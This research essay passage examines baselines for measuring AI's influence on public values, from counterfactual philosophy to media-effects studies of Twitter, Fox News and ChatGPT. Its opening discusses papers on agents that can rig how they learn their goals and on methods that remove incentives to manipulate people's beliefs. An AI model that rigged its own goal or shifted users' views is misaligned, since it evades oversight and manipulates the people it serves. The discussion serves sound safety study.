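A baseline is of little use if the system can tamper with it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while acting on it. In its running example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable because the agent's actions affect which goal it can expect to learn. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the goal and the agent can only discover them, as when both parents are certain to agree.

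Three instructions about an envelope illustrate how the reference point affects whether an agent can change its own goal. An agent told to follow the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal. An agent told to follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own. An agent told to follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on cannot change the goal either, because forging a note doesn't alter what would have been there otherwise. For public values, the first instruction resembles a snapshot baseline, the second a future survey of people who live with AI, and the third the no-AI counterfactual.

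To generalise the third instruction, a designer picks a default policy and defines the correct goal as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, the default was to walk straight to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. When both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary agent avoided asking and went for the money, while the agent with the counterfactual goal correctly fetched a stethoscope. But if the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct whenever the parents disagreed. The method protects the chosen answer from tampering but gives no reason to prefer that answer.

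Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is awkward for developers who keep updating an alignment target as the public responds. Fixing the target in advance would protect it from their systems' influence but leave developers unable to correct their mistakes.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method meant to remove a system's incentive to change people without forbidding change itself. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and suggests political beliefs as a possible example. The method rewards an action only for effects that don't run through the delicate part. In a toy example, an agent can reach an ice cream sooner by shoving a person off the path into a river. The method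 calculates the agent's reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by shoving and takes the long way round.

For beliefs, the designer has to decide what to put in place of "still on the path". Farquhar and colleagues suggest three options:

- forecast how the beliefs would develop under a trusted default policy, which requires a good simulation of the whole system
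- apply a rule for how the beliefs tend to change, which requires knowing their natural course
- hold the beliefs at a recorded value, which works if they would have changed little anyway

They consider the first of the three the most principled. In a simulated recommender system, all three reduced drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

None of them stopped the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even a random policy shifted their preferences. A system with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be true of political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many directions. That is an empirical assumption, and the experiment by Rahman and colleagues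 gives some reason to doubt it, because its chatbots shifted people's priorities without trying to persuade them.

### From one person to a society

The formal baselines correspond fairly closely to four ways of judging AI's influence on the public.

| Baseline for public values | Formal counterpart | Main weakness in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Starting state, initial reward | Blocks changes that AI did not cause |
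| No-AI counterfactual | Inaction since the start, natural reward evolution | Needs a believable inaction policy |
| Drift from the present | Stepwise inaction | Absorbs past influence |
| Idealised reflection | Privileged reward | Someone must choose the ideal |

Drift from the present is how values would change if AI stopped acting today. Unlike natural drift, it starts from values that AI has already influenced. Farquhar and colleagues' forecasts have the same limitation because they also start from the current state.

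Inaction is the weakest match. The models contain only one AI system, so switching it off removes all AI influence. In a society with many AI systems, the inaction policy of a single system gives only Y(0, A) from the previous section, because the others keep running. The no-AI counterfactual requires Y(0, N), which no single developer's policy would produce.

A society also has no cognitive state θ, so someone has to construct one from many people's views. An average could stay the same while half the population moved one way and half the other. It could also change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. The test of unambiguous desirability also becomes harder to pass, because each additional person adds more possible selves, each with a veto.

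Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could easily be adapted to groups by letting the reward functions stand for a collective's changing aggregate preferences. The notation would need little change, but the adaptation would also require a method of aggregation and a definition of inaction. Later papers have supplied parts of what is missing. Tomašev and colleagues extend the problem of changing preferences to societies, where values shift through cultural drift, generational change and sudden changes in conditions. They object both to alignment methods that adopt a fixed set of values and to assistants that treat a user's current preferences as the target. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents values in a decision process as a list of rewards, each measuring how well an action accords with one value.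 Such a list could describe what a society values at a given time. Using it to define AI's influence would also require a rule for how the society's values change with and without AI.

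## Should the standard be what people would value in a society without AI?

The no-AI counterfactual is the set of values a society would hold now if nobody had deployed AI. It would supply part of what these models lack. Wars, inflation and an ageing population would affect that society too, so they would not explain differences between its values and those of the present society unless AI has altered them.

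The proposal also allows values to keep changing. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot trained on Charlie's initial preferences encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that he might have questioned later without the chatbot. A no-AI baseline would include those later doubts, and for a whole society it would include moral change that happens independently of AI. Comparing actual values with this baseline would also show where AI had prevented change, as in the imagined world that keeps the values of 1956.

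### What would be missing, and since when?

An analyst imagining a society without AI might remove chatbots and recommendation feeds, and also search ranking, spam filters and automatic translation, which people used widely before ChatGPT. Twitter began ranking its home feed with machine learning in 2016, so a society that lost only its chatbots in November 2022 would already have had six years of that ranking.

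Even a single platform is hard to imagine without AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich list the parts that affect what a user sees. Besides the main ranking model, these include models that pick candidate posts, suggest accounts to follow, rank search results and score posts for toxicity, as well as hand-written rules about things like how often ads appear. Because these parts affect one another, Lum and Lazovich conclude that "the algorithm" is the entire system. An analyst imagining the platform without AI has to decide whether to remove the toxicity scores too, and whether human moderators would take over.

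The choice of which AI systems to imagine away can change the direction of the measured influence as well as its size. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nelson Goodman noticed that adding detail to the "if" part of a counterfactual can turn a true one into a false one. For example, a match would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen. Suppose support for a policy is 60% now, but would be 55% without chatbots and 62% without chatbots or recommendation feeds. Then chatbots raised support by 5 points, while chatbots and feeds together lowered it by 2.

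It also matters why the society has no AI. Legislators might have banned it, research might have stalled, or investors might have lost interest. A public that would support a ban probably already differs from the actual public in how much it trusts companies or welcomes change, and if we compared the two, we would mistakenly attribute that difference to AI.

### The nearest world without AI

Philosophers have an account of counterfactuals that might pick out one society from all these. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed its best-known versions in the late 1960s and early 1970s. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and some worlds are more similar to the actual one than others. Write f(w, A) for the set of worlds most similar to world w in which A is true. "If A had been true, C would have been true" then holds in w when

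f(w, A) ⊆ C,

which means that C is true in every world in that set. For the baseline, A is "nobody deployed AI" and C is some claim about what people value.

Similarity depends on what the speaker holds fixed. W. V. Quine's example was Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. One can say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb, keeping the weapons of 1950 fixed, or catapults, keeping his own knowledge fixed. Quine thought the choice depended more on the speaker's purpose than on any fact about the world. Lewis concluded that context, including the speaker's purpose, determines which possibilities count. A society without AI can likewise be imagined in different ways. If we keep other technology fixed, students without chatbots would have put their questions to search engines. If we keep the investment fixed, they might have used whatever else the technology companies had built with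 the money.

Lewis later suggested default priorities under which, roughly, the nearest world matches actual history exactly for as long as possible and then departs from it through a small, local change. This works fairly well for single events. In the nearest world without ChatGPT, perhaps OpenAI cancels the launch, but a competitor probably releases something similar before long. Stopping every company would take either many coincidences at once or an earlier change that alters far more of history, such as the failure of deep learning research a decade before, and it isn't clear which of those worlds is nearer.

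Stalnaker held that there is always exactly one nearest world, while Lewis allowed ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives the example of a 32-year-old who says, "If I were older, I would be 35." If all the worlds where they are older are tied, then on Lewis's view it is false that they would be 35 and also false that they wouldn't be. On Stalnaker's view one of the two statements is true, but it is indeterminate which, just as it can be indeterminate whether a reddish-orange patch is red.

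For a baseline, the two views have much the same consequence. Let F be the set of no-AI worlds that tie for nearest (or, for Stalnaker, that are equally good candidates for the nearest), and let S(v) be support for a policy in world v. If actual support is 60%, AI's influence runs

from 60 − max S(v) to 60 − min S(v), for v in F.

If support in these worlds ranges from 54% to 58%, then AI raised support by between 2 and 6 points, and no single figure in that range is correct. Better data could show what would happen in each of these worlds, but not which of them is the baseline.

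The range is likely to widen with time. A month after history splits, these worlds contain almost the same people in the same jobs under the same governments. Later, a close election has different winners in different worlds, and the winners pass laws that change what people consider normal. People take different jobs, make different friends and pick up different opinions from them. After twenty years, support might range from 45% to 70%, and there would no longer be a fact about whether AI had raised or lowered it.

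Values might differ less between possible worlds than individual lives do. If economic security and stable institutions shape what a generation values, as the surveys that Kanwal and Tran cite suggest, worlds with quite different elections could still end up with similar values. But AI may well affect economic security and institutions too, so removing it could change the conditions that would otherwise keep these worlds' values similar.

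### People who would never have been born

After some decades, a society with AI and one without it would not contain the same people. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that who exists depends on when their parents conceived them. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. He asked how many people could truthfully claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. AI also affects where people live, when they work and whom they meet. Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. If a choice determines who will exist, it is hard to say that the choice makes those people worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise.

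The problem hardly arises for chatbots in a current survey of adults, because everyone surveyed was born well before ChatGPT. The first people conceived after its release will turn 18 in 2041. The problem arises sooner if the counterfactual also removes older AI systems. For example, some of today's teenagers would not exist without the matching algorithms of dating sites.

Holland's Y(t) − Y(c) has no second term for someone who would not have existed without AI. There is nothing this person would have valued instead, so we can't say how far AI has moved them. An analyst can still compare averages for a country, since it can remain the same country with different inhabitants, but the difference need not reflect any change in individuals' views. Suppose that support for a policy in 2100 is 60%, that it would have been 50% without AI, and that no adult in either society would have existed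 in the other. AI would have raised the country's support by 10 points without moving any of these adults from a view they would otherwise have held.

This is a more serious problem for the authorising use. If legislators followed the 50%, they would be deferring to hypothetical people over living ones. They could not justify this by saying that the living had lost touch with their original values, because the living never held the values of the hypothetical people.

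### Would hypothetical agreement bind anyone?

Even if the people are the same, it is unclear why the views they would have held should bind them. Ronald Dworkin raised a similar objection to John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, not knowing what it was worth, but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to force a sale at that price on Wednesday on the grounds that the owner would have agreed to it on Monday.

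People in a society without AI may be in the position of the owner on Monday. Suppose a man distrusted his immigrant neighbours until a translation app allowed him to talk with them. Without AI he would still distrust them, but that gives him no reason to vote as if he still distrusted them now.

Hypothetical consent does sometimes carry weight. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would agree to the operation, but only because the patient cannot answer. If the patient wakes up and refuses, the surgeon has to stop. The living public, like the patient who has woken up, can answer. A defender of the baseline could reply that AI has corrupted the public's answer, as it corrupted Alice's contentment with her diet, and that the views people would have held without AI are the best guide left. That is a serious worry in some cases, but a gap between actual and counterfactual views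 does not establish corruption, because the man with the translation app shows the same kind of gap without it. A large gap is a reason to find out how people changed their minds.

### Is a feed without an algorithm neutral?

A society without AI would still have propaganda, advertising and newspapers that push their owners' politics, and it would lack any corrections AI had made. Researchers who study whether a social media platform's algorithm amplifies some content have a smaller version of this problem, because they disagree about what an unamplified feed would look like.

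Twitter created an unusually good opportunity to measure this. When it introduced its machine-learned feed in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users, who kept seeing posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users. They defined amplification as

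(share of the ranked group who saw the posts ÷ share of the control group who saw them) − 1.

At 0%, users in the two groups are equally likely to see the posts. At 100%, users with ranked feeds are twice as likely to see them.

Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. There was no significant difference in Germany. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

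When the researchers measured politicians individually, party made no significant difference. Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each go from reaching 100 users to 200. If they used to share one audience and now reach separate ones, their party's reach rises from 100 to 400. If they used to reach separate audiences and now share one, it stays at 200. So even with the same baseline, the result depends on whether one measures parties or individual politicians.

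The algorithm influenced the control group too. Its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had shared, and Huszár and colleagues expected this to make their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the experiment had contributed to changes in the system under study.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, consider a chronological feed a reasonable baseline for Twitter but deny that it is neutral. Chronological feeds reward accounts that post often, have no defence against spam and can contain more borderline material than ranked feeds. On YouTube, a list of every new video would be essentially useless. The baseline could instead be a textbook algorithm or the platform's own previous algorithm, but neither is obviously neutral.

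Experiments show that removing a feed's algorithm removes both what it promotes and what it filters out. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. On Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking by engagement amplified partisanship and hostility to the other side by 0.24 standard deviations each, compared with a chronological feed.

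A deeper objection, from Lum and Lazovich, is that a chronological feed shows posts from accounts a user follows, many of which the user found through the platform's algorithms. They simulated 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution. The simulated ranking algorithm gave some accounts an unearned boost, and users followed some of the accounts they saw. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich divided the favoured accounts' exposure under the ranking by their exposure under a chronological feed. With the same boost throughout, the ratio was about 1, which would suggest no amplification. If the first 50 rounds had been free of bias, the ratio would have reached about 4 for large boosts. When the boost was strong at first and small later, the ratio fell below 1, so the favoured accounts seemed disadvantaged.

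A simulated chronological feed can inherit the same bias. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) had no direct record of who followed whom, so it counted users as following the accounts they had recently engaged with. What people engage with depends partly on what the algorithm has already shown them.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Among people who had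 been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

Participants had chosen their original feeds, so some of this asymmetry could reflect differences between the two kinds of user. A small sample probably doesn't explain it, because about three times as many participants had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. If the result holds for AI more broadly, a society that switched AI off today would be a poor stand-in for one that never had it.

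### Measuring one effect at a time

The counterfactual is much easier to defend when it covers one issue over a short period and isn't used to decide which values should count. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *An Introduction to My Project*, agrees that there is no neutral baseline for amplification, but he doesn't see this as a problem because the most suitable definition depends on the question. Gauthier and colleagues asked how one platform's feed affected its users' opinions over seven weeks, compared with a chronological feed. The same people would have existed either way, and their lives had little time to diverge. A reader can accept the estimate of 0.12 standard deviations and still think chronological feeds are unfair.

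Propaganda does not prevent this kind of measurement either. Suppose support for a policy is 60% with AI and 57% without it, and propaganda accounts for 5 points of support in both cases. The propaganda cancels out, and AI's effect is 3 points. If chatbots had talked some people out of believing the propaganda, it would not cancel completely, but the estimate should include that difference because AI caused it.

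A narrow estimate may not apply for long. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an experiment on the social network Bluesky, an engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before an election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Analysts also can't add up narrow estimates to get AI's total influence. In the earlier example, removing chatbots lowered support by 5 points, but removing chatbots and feeds together raised it by 2. A study of chatbots alone would not have shown this. No country has a control group like Twitter's, so researchers must estimate the missing figure by other means.

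## Can past media rollouts show what opinion would be without AI?

One way to estimate what opinion would be without AI is to compare places that a new technology reached at different times. Economists have done this for cable television, a partisan news channel, soap operas and mobile internet, using the places still without the technology as the baseline. A few researchers have tried something similar with ChatGPT. The older studies give fairly good evidence that media can shift attitudes, sometimes within months. But they relied on large numbers of people still without access to the new medium, and such people are hard to find for AI.

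### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose that 62% of people support a policy in regions where 60% of adults use chatbots, and 54% support it in regions where only 20% do. The gap is 8 points, but some of it may be older than chatbots. If support before ChatGPT was 50% in the high-use regions and 46% in the low-use ones, then 4 of the 8 points were there already. A difference-in-differences, which appeared earlier in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, removes them by comparing changes:

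(H₁ − H₀) − (L₁ − L₀) = (62 − 50) − (54 − 46) = 4.

H is support in the high-use regions, L is support in the low-use regions, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates.

Treating these 4 points as AI's effect requires the parallel-trends assumption, which is that support would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of region without AI. Researchers can't check this directly, so they usually check whether support changed by similar amounts in both groups before AI arrived. If it did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven.

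There is a second assumption that is easier to overlook. Write g for the change that would have happened without AI and a for the change that AI added. Each region's actual change is g + a, so the estimate equals

(a_H − a_L) + (g_H − g_L).

If trends are parallel, the second bracket is zero. The first bracket equals AI's whole effect in the high-use regions only if a_L is also zero, meaning AI changed nothing in the low-use regions. The economists who studied television worried mostly about the second bracket, but for AI the first is at least as much of a problem.

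### Cable television in Indian villages

The study closest to the question of values, *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007), looks at women's status in India. It used data from 2,700 households in 180 villages and Delhi neighbourhoods, surveyed every year from 2001 to 2003. Cable TV reached 21 of the villages during those years. The most popular shows portrayed city life, with women who worked outside the home, controlled money and had fewer children than women in the villages.

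Jensen and Oster compared each woman's answers over time. Comparing places with and without cable would have been misleading. Women in places with cable thought wife-beating acceptable in more situations, largely because cable was common in the state of Tamil Nadu, where acceptance of beating was unusually high for other reasons. After cable arrived, the number of situations in which women accepted beating, out of six in the questionnaire, fell by 0.19 from an average of about 1.6. The share who wanted their next child to be a boy fell by 12 percentage points. An index of women's autonomy rose by 0.19 standard deviations, about as much as five and a half more years of schooling would predict. The villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average.

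The evidence for parallel trends is encouraging but limited. In the villages that got cable in 2003, attitudes had barely changed between 2001 and 2002, but that is one year of data from 11 villages. Jensen and Oster also acknowledged that women might have learned from television which answers interviewers wanted to hear, so they also looked at behaviour that is harder to misreport. They found that girls' school enrolment rose by 3.5 points and that women had fewer births and pregnancies. *The Power of TV* (2009), their published article, also reports significant falls in son preference and in the acceptability of domestic violence.

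Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and mostly reproduced the published numbers, but they found several of the results weaker than they had looked. Cable had almost no effect on women without any education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. The original article also misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. It mentioned a wife whose family fails to provide expected jewellery, but because a dowry murder case was in the news, the interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misuses household money. This question showed one of the clearest responses to cable. Without it, the effect on the index shrank from −0.161 to −0.107 and was only marginally significant. Cable also made no difference to the share of women who rejected beating in every situation. The result for autonomy held up better.

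The economist Berk Özler criticised an earlier version of this replication in Development Impact's *How scientific are scientific replications?*. He objected to dropping the question with the strongest response and to running 54 subgroup tests without correcting for their number. He also quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of building the index made the result insignificant. That is a reasonable defence of the average effect, but it does less to answer the finding about women without education, since Jensen and Oster's own working paper had found larger effects among better-educated women. Iversen and Palmer-Jones's concern about statistical power also remains, because every estimate depends on 21 villages. With so few, a study will often miss modest effects, and those it detects are more likely to be flukes or exaggerated.

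On balance, cable probably did change some attitudes quickly among women with some schooling. How far it changed them is much less certain.

### Fox News and the choice of comparison towns

Studies with larger samples still need the right comparison. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) covers 9,256 US towns. The conservative Fox News Channel launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 about a fifth of these towns had it on cable. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years, depending on which cable company served them and when that company signed a contract to carry it.

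In towns that got Fox News, the average Republican share of the two-party presidential vote rose from 47.9% in 1996 to 53.8% in 2000. In the other towns it rose from 46.7% to 53.8%. The difference-in-differences is

(53.8 − 47.9) − (53.8 − 46.7) = −1.2,

which would mean that a conservative channel cost Republicans votes. Weighting towns by their number of voters brings this to −0.25, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. But towns with Fox News were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried many more channels. DellaVigna and Kaplan adjusted for these differences and compared towns within the same congressional district or the same county. The estimate then became positive, at 0.4 to 0.7 points.

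DellaVigna and Kaplan had good reasons for preferring the local comparison, even though the choice may look like a search for the expected answer. Within a district, and after the adjustments, neither a town's demographics nor its earlier voting predicted whether it would get Fox News. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there can't be one. Getting Fox News by 2000 did not predict how a town's vote had changed before the channel existed. Still, the sign of the estimate depended on which towns served as the baseline. Regions with high and low AI use also differ in age, income and urbanisation, so a simple comparison of them could go wrong in the same way.

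The result also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Turnout rose too, especially in Democratic-leaning districts, and DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute at least part of the effect to conservatives who would otherwise not have voted. These voters are much like the existing supporters in the petition experiment.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later obtained better records of which cable systems carried Fox News. Nearly 40% of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking the channel on cable in 2000 actually had it. A control group can therefore contain many exposed people without the researchers knowing, even when exposure is as concrete as having a channel on cable.

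By the later elections in Martin and Yurukoglu's study, almost every cable system carried Fox News, so they used differences in its position in the local line-up instead of its availability. Viewers watch a channel more if it comes earlier. The position did not predict how an area had voted before Fox News existed, or how much local satellite subscribers, who had a different line-up, watched Fox News. When an earlier position led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share among them rose by 0.3 points. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news*, John McCain's 2008 vote share was 0.27 points higher for every ten positions earlier in the line-up.

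To estimate what would have happened without Fox News, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which viewers choose news that suits their ideology and the news then shifts their ideology. In the model, removing the channel would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched and the channel became more conservative. The later figures depend heavily on the model because almost no places without the channel were left for comparison. An estimate from a medium's first few years may therefore be a poor guide to its later influence, which is a reason for caution about any study of ChatGPT's first months.

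### Soap operas and mobile internet

Measuring slower changes requires a longer rollout. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used the gradual spread of Rede Globo, the network that dominated Brazilian soap operas, from the 1960s to the 1990s. Most leading female characters in its soaps had one child or none, at a time when large families were common. After the signal reached an area, women there had fewer children than women in areas still waiting for it, and the effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents there were also more likely to name children after soap opera characters, which suggests they were paying attention to these particular programmes. This is some of the best evidence that entertainment can change how people live without telling them to. But it depended on decades of staggered expansion, and lower fertility could reflect new aspirations,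 new information or a change in what people consider worthwhile.

The effect of a medium can also depend on what people had before it arrived. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of 3G mobile coverage with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As coverage expanded in a region, approval of the government fell on average. The fall was larger where the government censored the traditional press but not the internet, probably because people were learning things that had been kept out of newspapers. There was no such fall where the government censored the internet. Because the same technology moved opinion in some countries and not in others, there is no general "media effect" to subtract from present opinion to estimate what it would be without AI.

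### ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on a single day rather than town by town, so researchers have had to find control groups elsewhere.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) used the previous year as its baseline. The researchers collected about 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users of Reddit's largest political forum, from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release and from the same months a year earlier. A program scored each text from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by comparing its wording with the phrases that each side used in Congress in 2021. The researchers then subtracted the earlier year's change from the change around the release. After this subtraction, liberal-leaning users had moved by −0.0030 and conservative-leaning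 users by +0.0026, so each group had apparently moved further towards its own side.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as polarisation caused by ChatGPT. They consider the effect substantial despite the tiny coefficients because most comments score close to zero, so a shift of this size would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They also found that replies that a detector classified as AI-written tended to share the slant of the post they answered, and that hostility in the forum fell.

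The coefficients can be added up to give each group's average position in each period, relative to autumn 2021:

| Users | Sep–Nov 2021 | Dec 2021–Feb 2022 | Sep–Nov 2022 | Dec 2022–Feb 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative-leaning | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

Users barely moved politically when ChatGPT arrived. Liberal-leaning users moved left by 0.0001, and conservative-leaning users moved left, towards the centre, by 0.0003. Nearly all of the estimated polarisation comes from the control year, when both groups moved towards the centre by 0.0029. The estimate therefore assumes that both groups would have made the same move a year later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

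There is good reason to doubt this, because Wang and colleagues classified users as liberal or conservative by their average score between June and the start of December 2021, a period that includes the first column of the table. Some users were in the liberal group only because they happened to write a few liberal-sounding comments in those months. Their later comments would look more moderate even if their views had not changed, a pattern called regression to the mean. In the control year, the sorting used the "before" comments but not the "after" comments, so the groups would seem to moderate. In the ChatGPT year, both sets of comments came after the sorting, so this shift would not appear. Subtracting one year from the other would then show polarisation even if no one's views had changed.

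The other results fit this explanation well. The effect was about four times as large among users who commented rarely, whose averages are more likely to be extreme by chance. Users near the centre, who had little room to regress, hardly moved. Regression would also produce a break right at the anniversary of ChatGPT's release, when the sorting period ended, so the lack of an earlier trend doesn't rule it out. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that infrequent commenters were using ChatGPT, since their comments became longer and more machine-like compared with the year before. But this result also comes from the control year. Around ChatGPT's release itself, their comments barely changed in length, and the detector rated them as slightly more human.

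Sorting users by comments from before both years would be a simple check. Until someone does this, the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT polarised the forum. The finding about AI-written replies is separate because it compares replies with one another. But it depends on the detector's accuracy, and a reply that merely repeats a post's vocabulary would score as sharing its slant.

A government ban can provide a more conventional control group. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there from the end of March 2023 until late April, while it remained available in neighbouring countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the coding platform GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then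 recovered, as more people used tools to get round the block. The study shows researchers can use a ban this way, but it has no data on opinions. Unlike coding output, which fell immediately, opinions formed over months of use might outlast a four-week ban, just as the effects of X's algorithm outlasted its removal.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, compared households within one country, using the web browsing of more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. For each household, they calculated how much of its 2021 browsing was on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. This measure predicted who would adopt ChatGPT, and they used it as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in adoption that supposedly affects the outcome only through adoption. They found that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing and left the time spent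 on productive online tasks unchanged.

Someone could survey a panel like this about politics or morality. The estimate would be fragile, however. A household one standard deviation higher on the measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. In its simplest form, an instrument's estimate is

difference in the outcome ÷ difference in adoption,

so any difference in opinion would be divided by 0.025, or multiplied by 40. Suppose households that did a lot of research online in 2021 had moved 0.2 points further towards some policy for reasons unrelated to AI. The analysis would report that ChatGPT had shifted its adopters by 8 points. For leisure browsing, this risk may be tolerable because the measured effect was so large. Opinions usually move much less.

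### Why AI leaves so few control groups

Villages without cable in 2002 had no cable at all, whereas today's low-use regions have chatbots but fewer people who use them. Countries that block ChatGPT often have chatbots of their own. The people who use AI least also differ from everyone else. Blank and colleagues found that younger and richer households adopted ChatGPT faster, and that the gap widened over time. A low-use group is therefore increasingly old and poor, and its opinions may already have been changing differently before AI arrived.

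Spillovers make the problem worse. In Indian villages with cable, 58% of women with some education who had no television at home watched every week, compared with 27% in villages without cable. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found that autonomy rose in homes without a set. Jensen and Oster could include this effect because they compared whole villages. A comparison of homes with and without a television would have counted these women as unexposed and missed part of cable's effect. With AI, spillovers may spread across a whole country or among everyone who reads a particular language. There are few groups that large to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

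Spillovers usually make AI's influence look too small, but they can also make it look too large. If people in low-use regions hear about AI and react against the views they associate with it, a_L is negative and the estimate is larger than AI's effect on the high-use regions.

Comparing towns with and without a channel misses any effect that reaches the whole country at once. DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute 0.4 to 0.7 points of Republican vote share to having Fox News, but Republicans gained about 3.5 points across their towns between 1996 and 2000. Most of that gain presumably had nothing to do with the channel. But if Fox News had led other networks or the campaigns to change what they said nationwide, towns without it would have heard the new message too. That influence would be part of the 3.5 points but not of the estimate. Similarly, if journalists everywhere begin to draft articles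 with the same few AI models, readers will be affected alike in regions where AI use is high and regions where it is low.

Television also showed every viewer the same programme, so researchers knew which direction of change to expect. An assistant adapts to each user and may push different users in opposite directions. A difference-in-differences on average support would miss any shifts that cancel out. Researchers could instead measure changes in the spread of opinion, or track people with different starting views separately. The second approach has to avoid the sorting problem in the Reddit study, and both need many more respondents than a comparison of averages.

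### What bounds are still possible?

Even without an unexposed group, researchers can sometimes limit how large AI's effect could be. In the example at the start of this section, support rose by 12 points in the high-use regions and by 8 in the low-use ones. Suppose researchers are willing to assume three things:

- AI did not lower support in the low-use regions.
- Without AI, the two kinds of region would have changed by amounts within 2 points of each other.
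- Without AI, support in the high-use regions would not have fallen.

The second assumption is weaker than strict parallel trends and allows the 4-point estimate to be wrong by up to 2 points either way. AI therefore added between 2 and 6 points more in the high-use regions than in the low-use ones. Since AI did not lower support in the low-use regions, its total effect in the high-use regions was at least 2 points. Under the third assumption, AI caused no more than the whole rise, so its total effect was at most 12 points. Without AI, support in the high-use regions would have been between 50% and 60%.

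That range is wide, but it could still settle some questions. For example, a developer would learn from it that, without AI, most people in these regions would not have opposed the policy. Readers can also challenge each assumption separately. Someone who thinks the old trend was downward can reject the third, which raises the upper limit.

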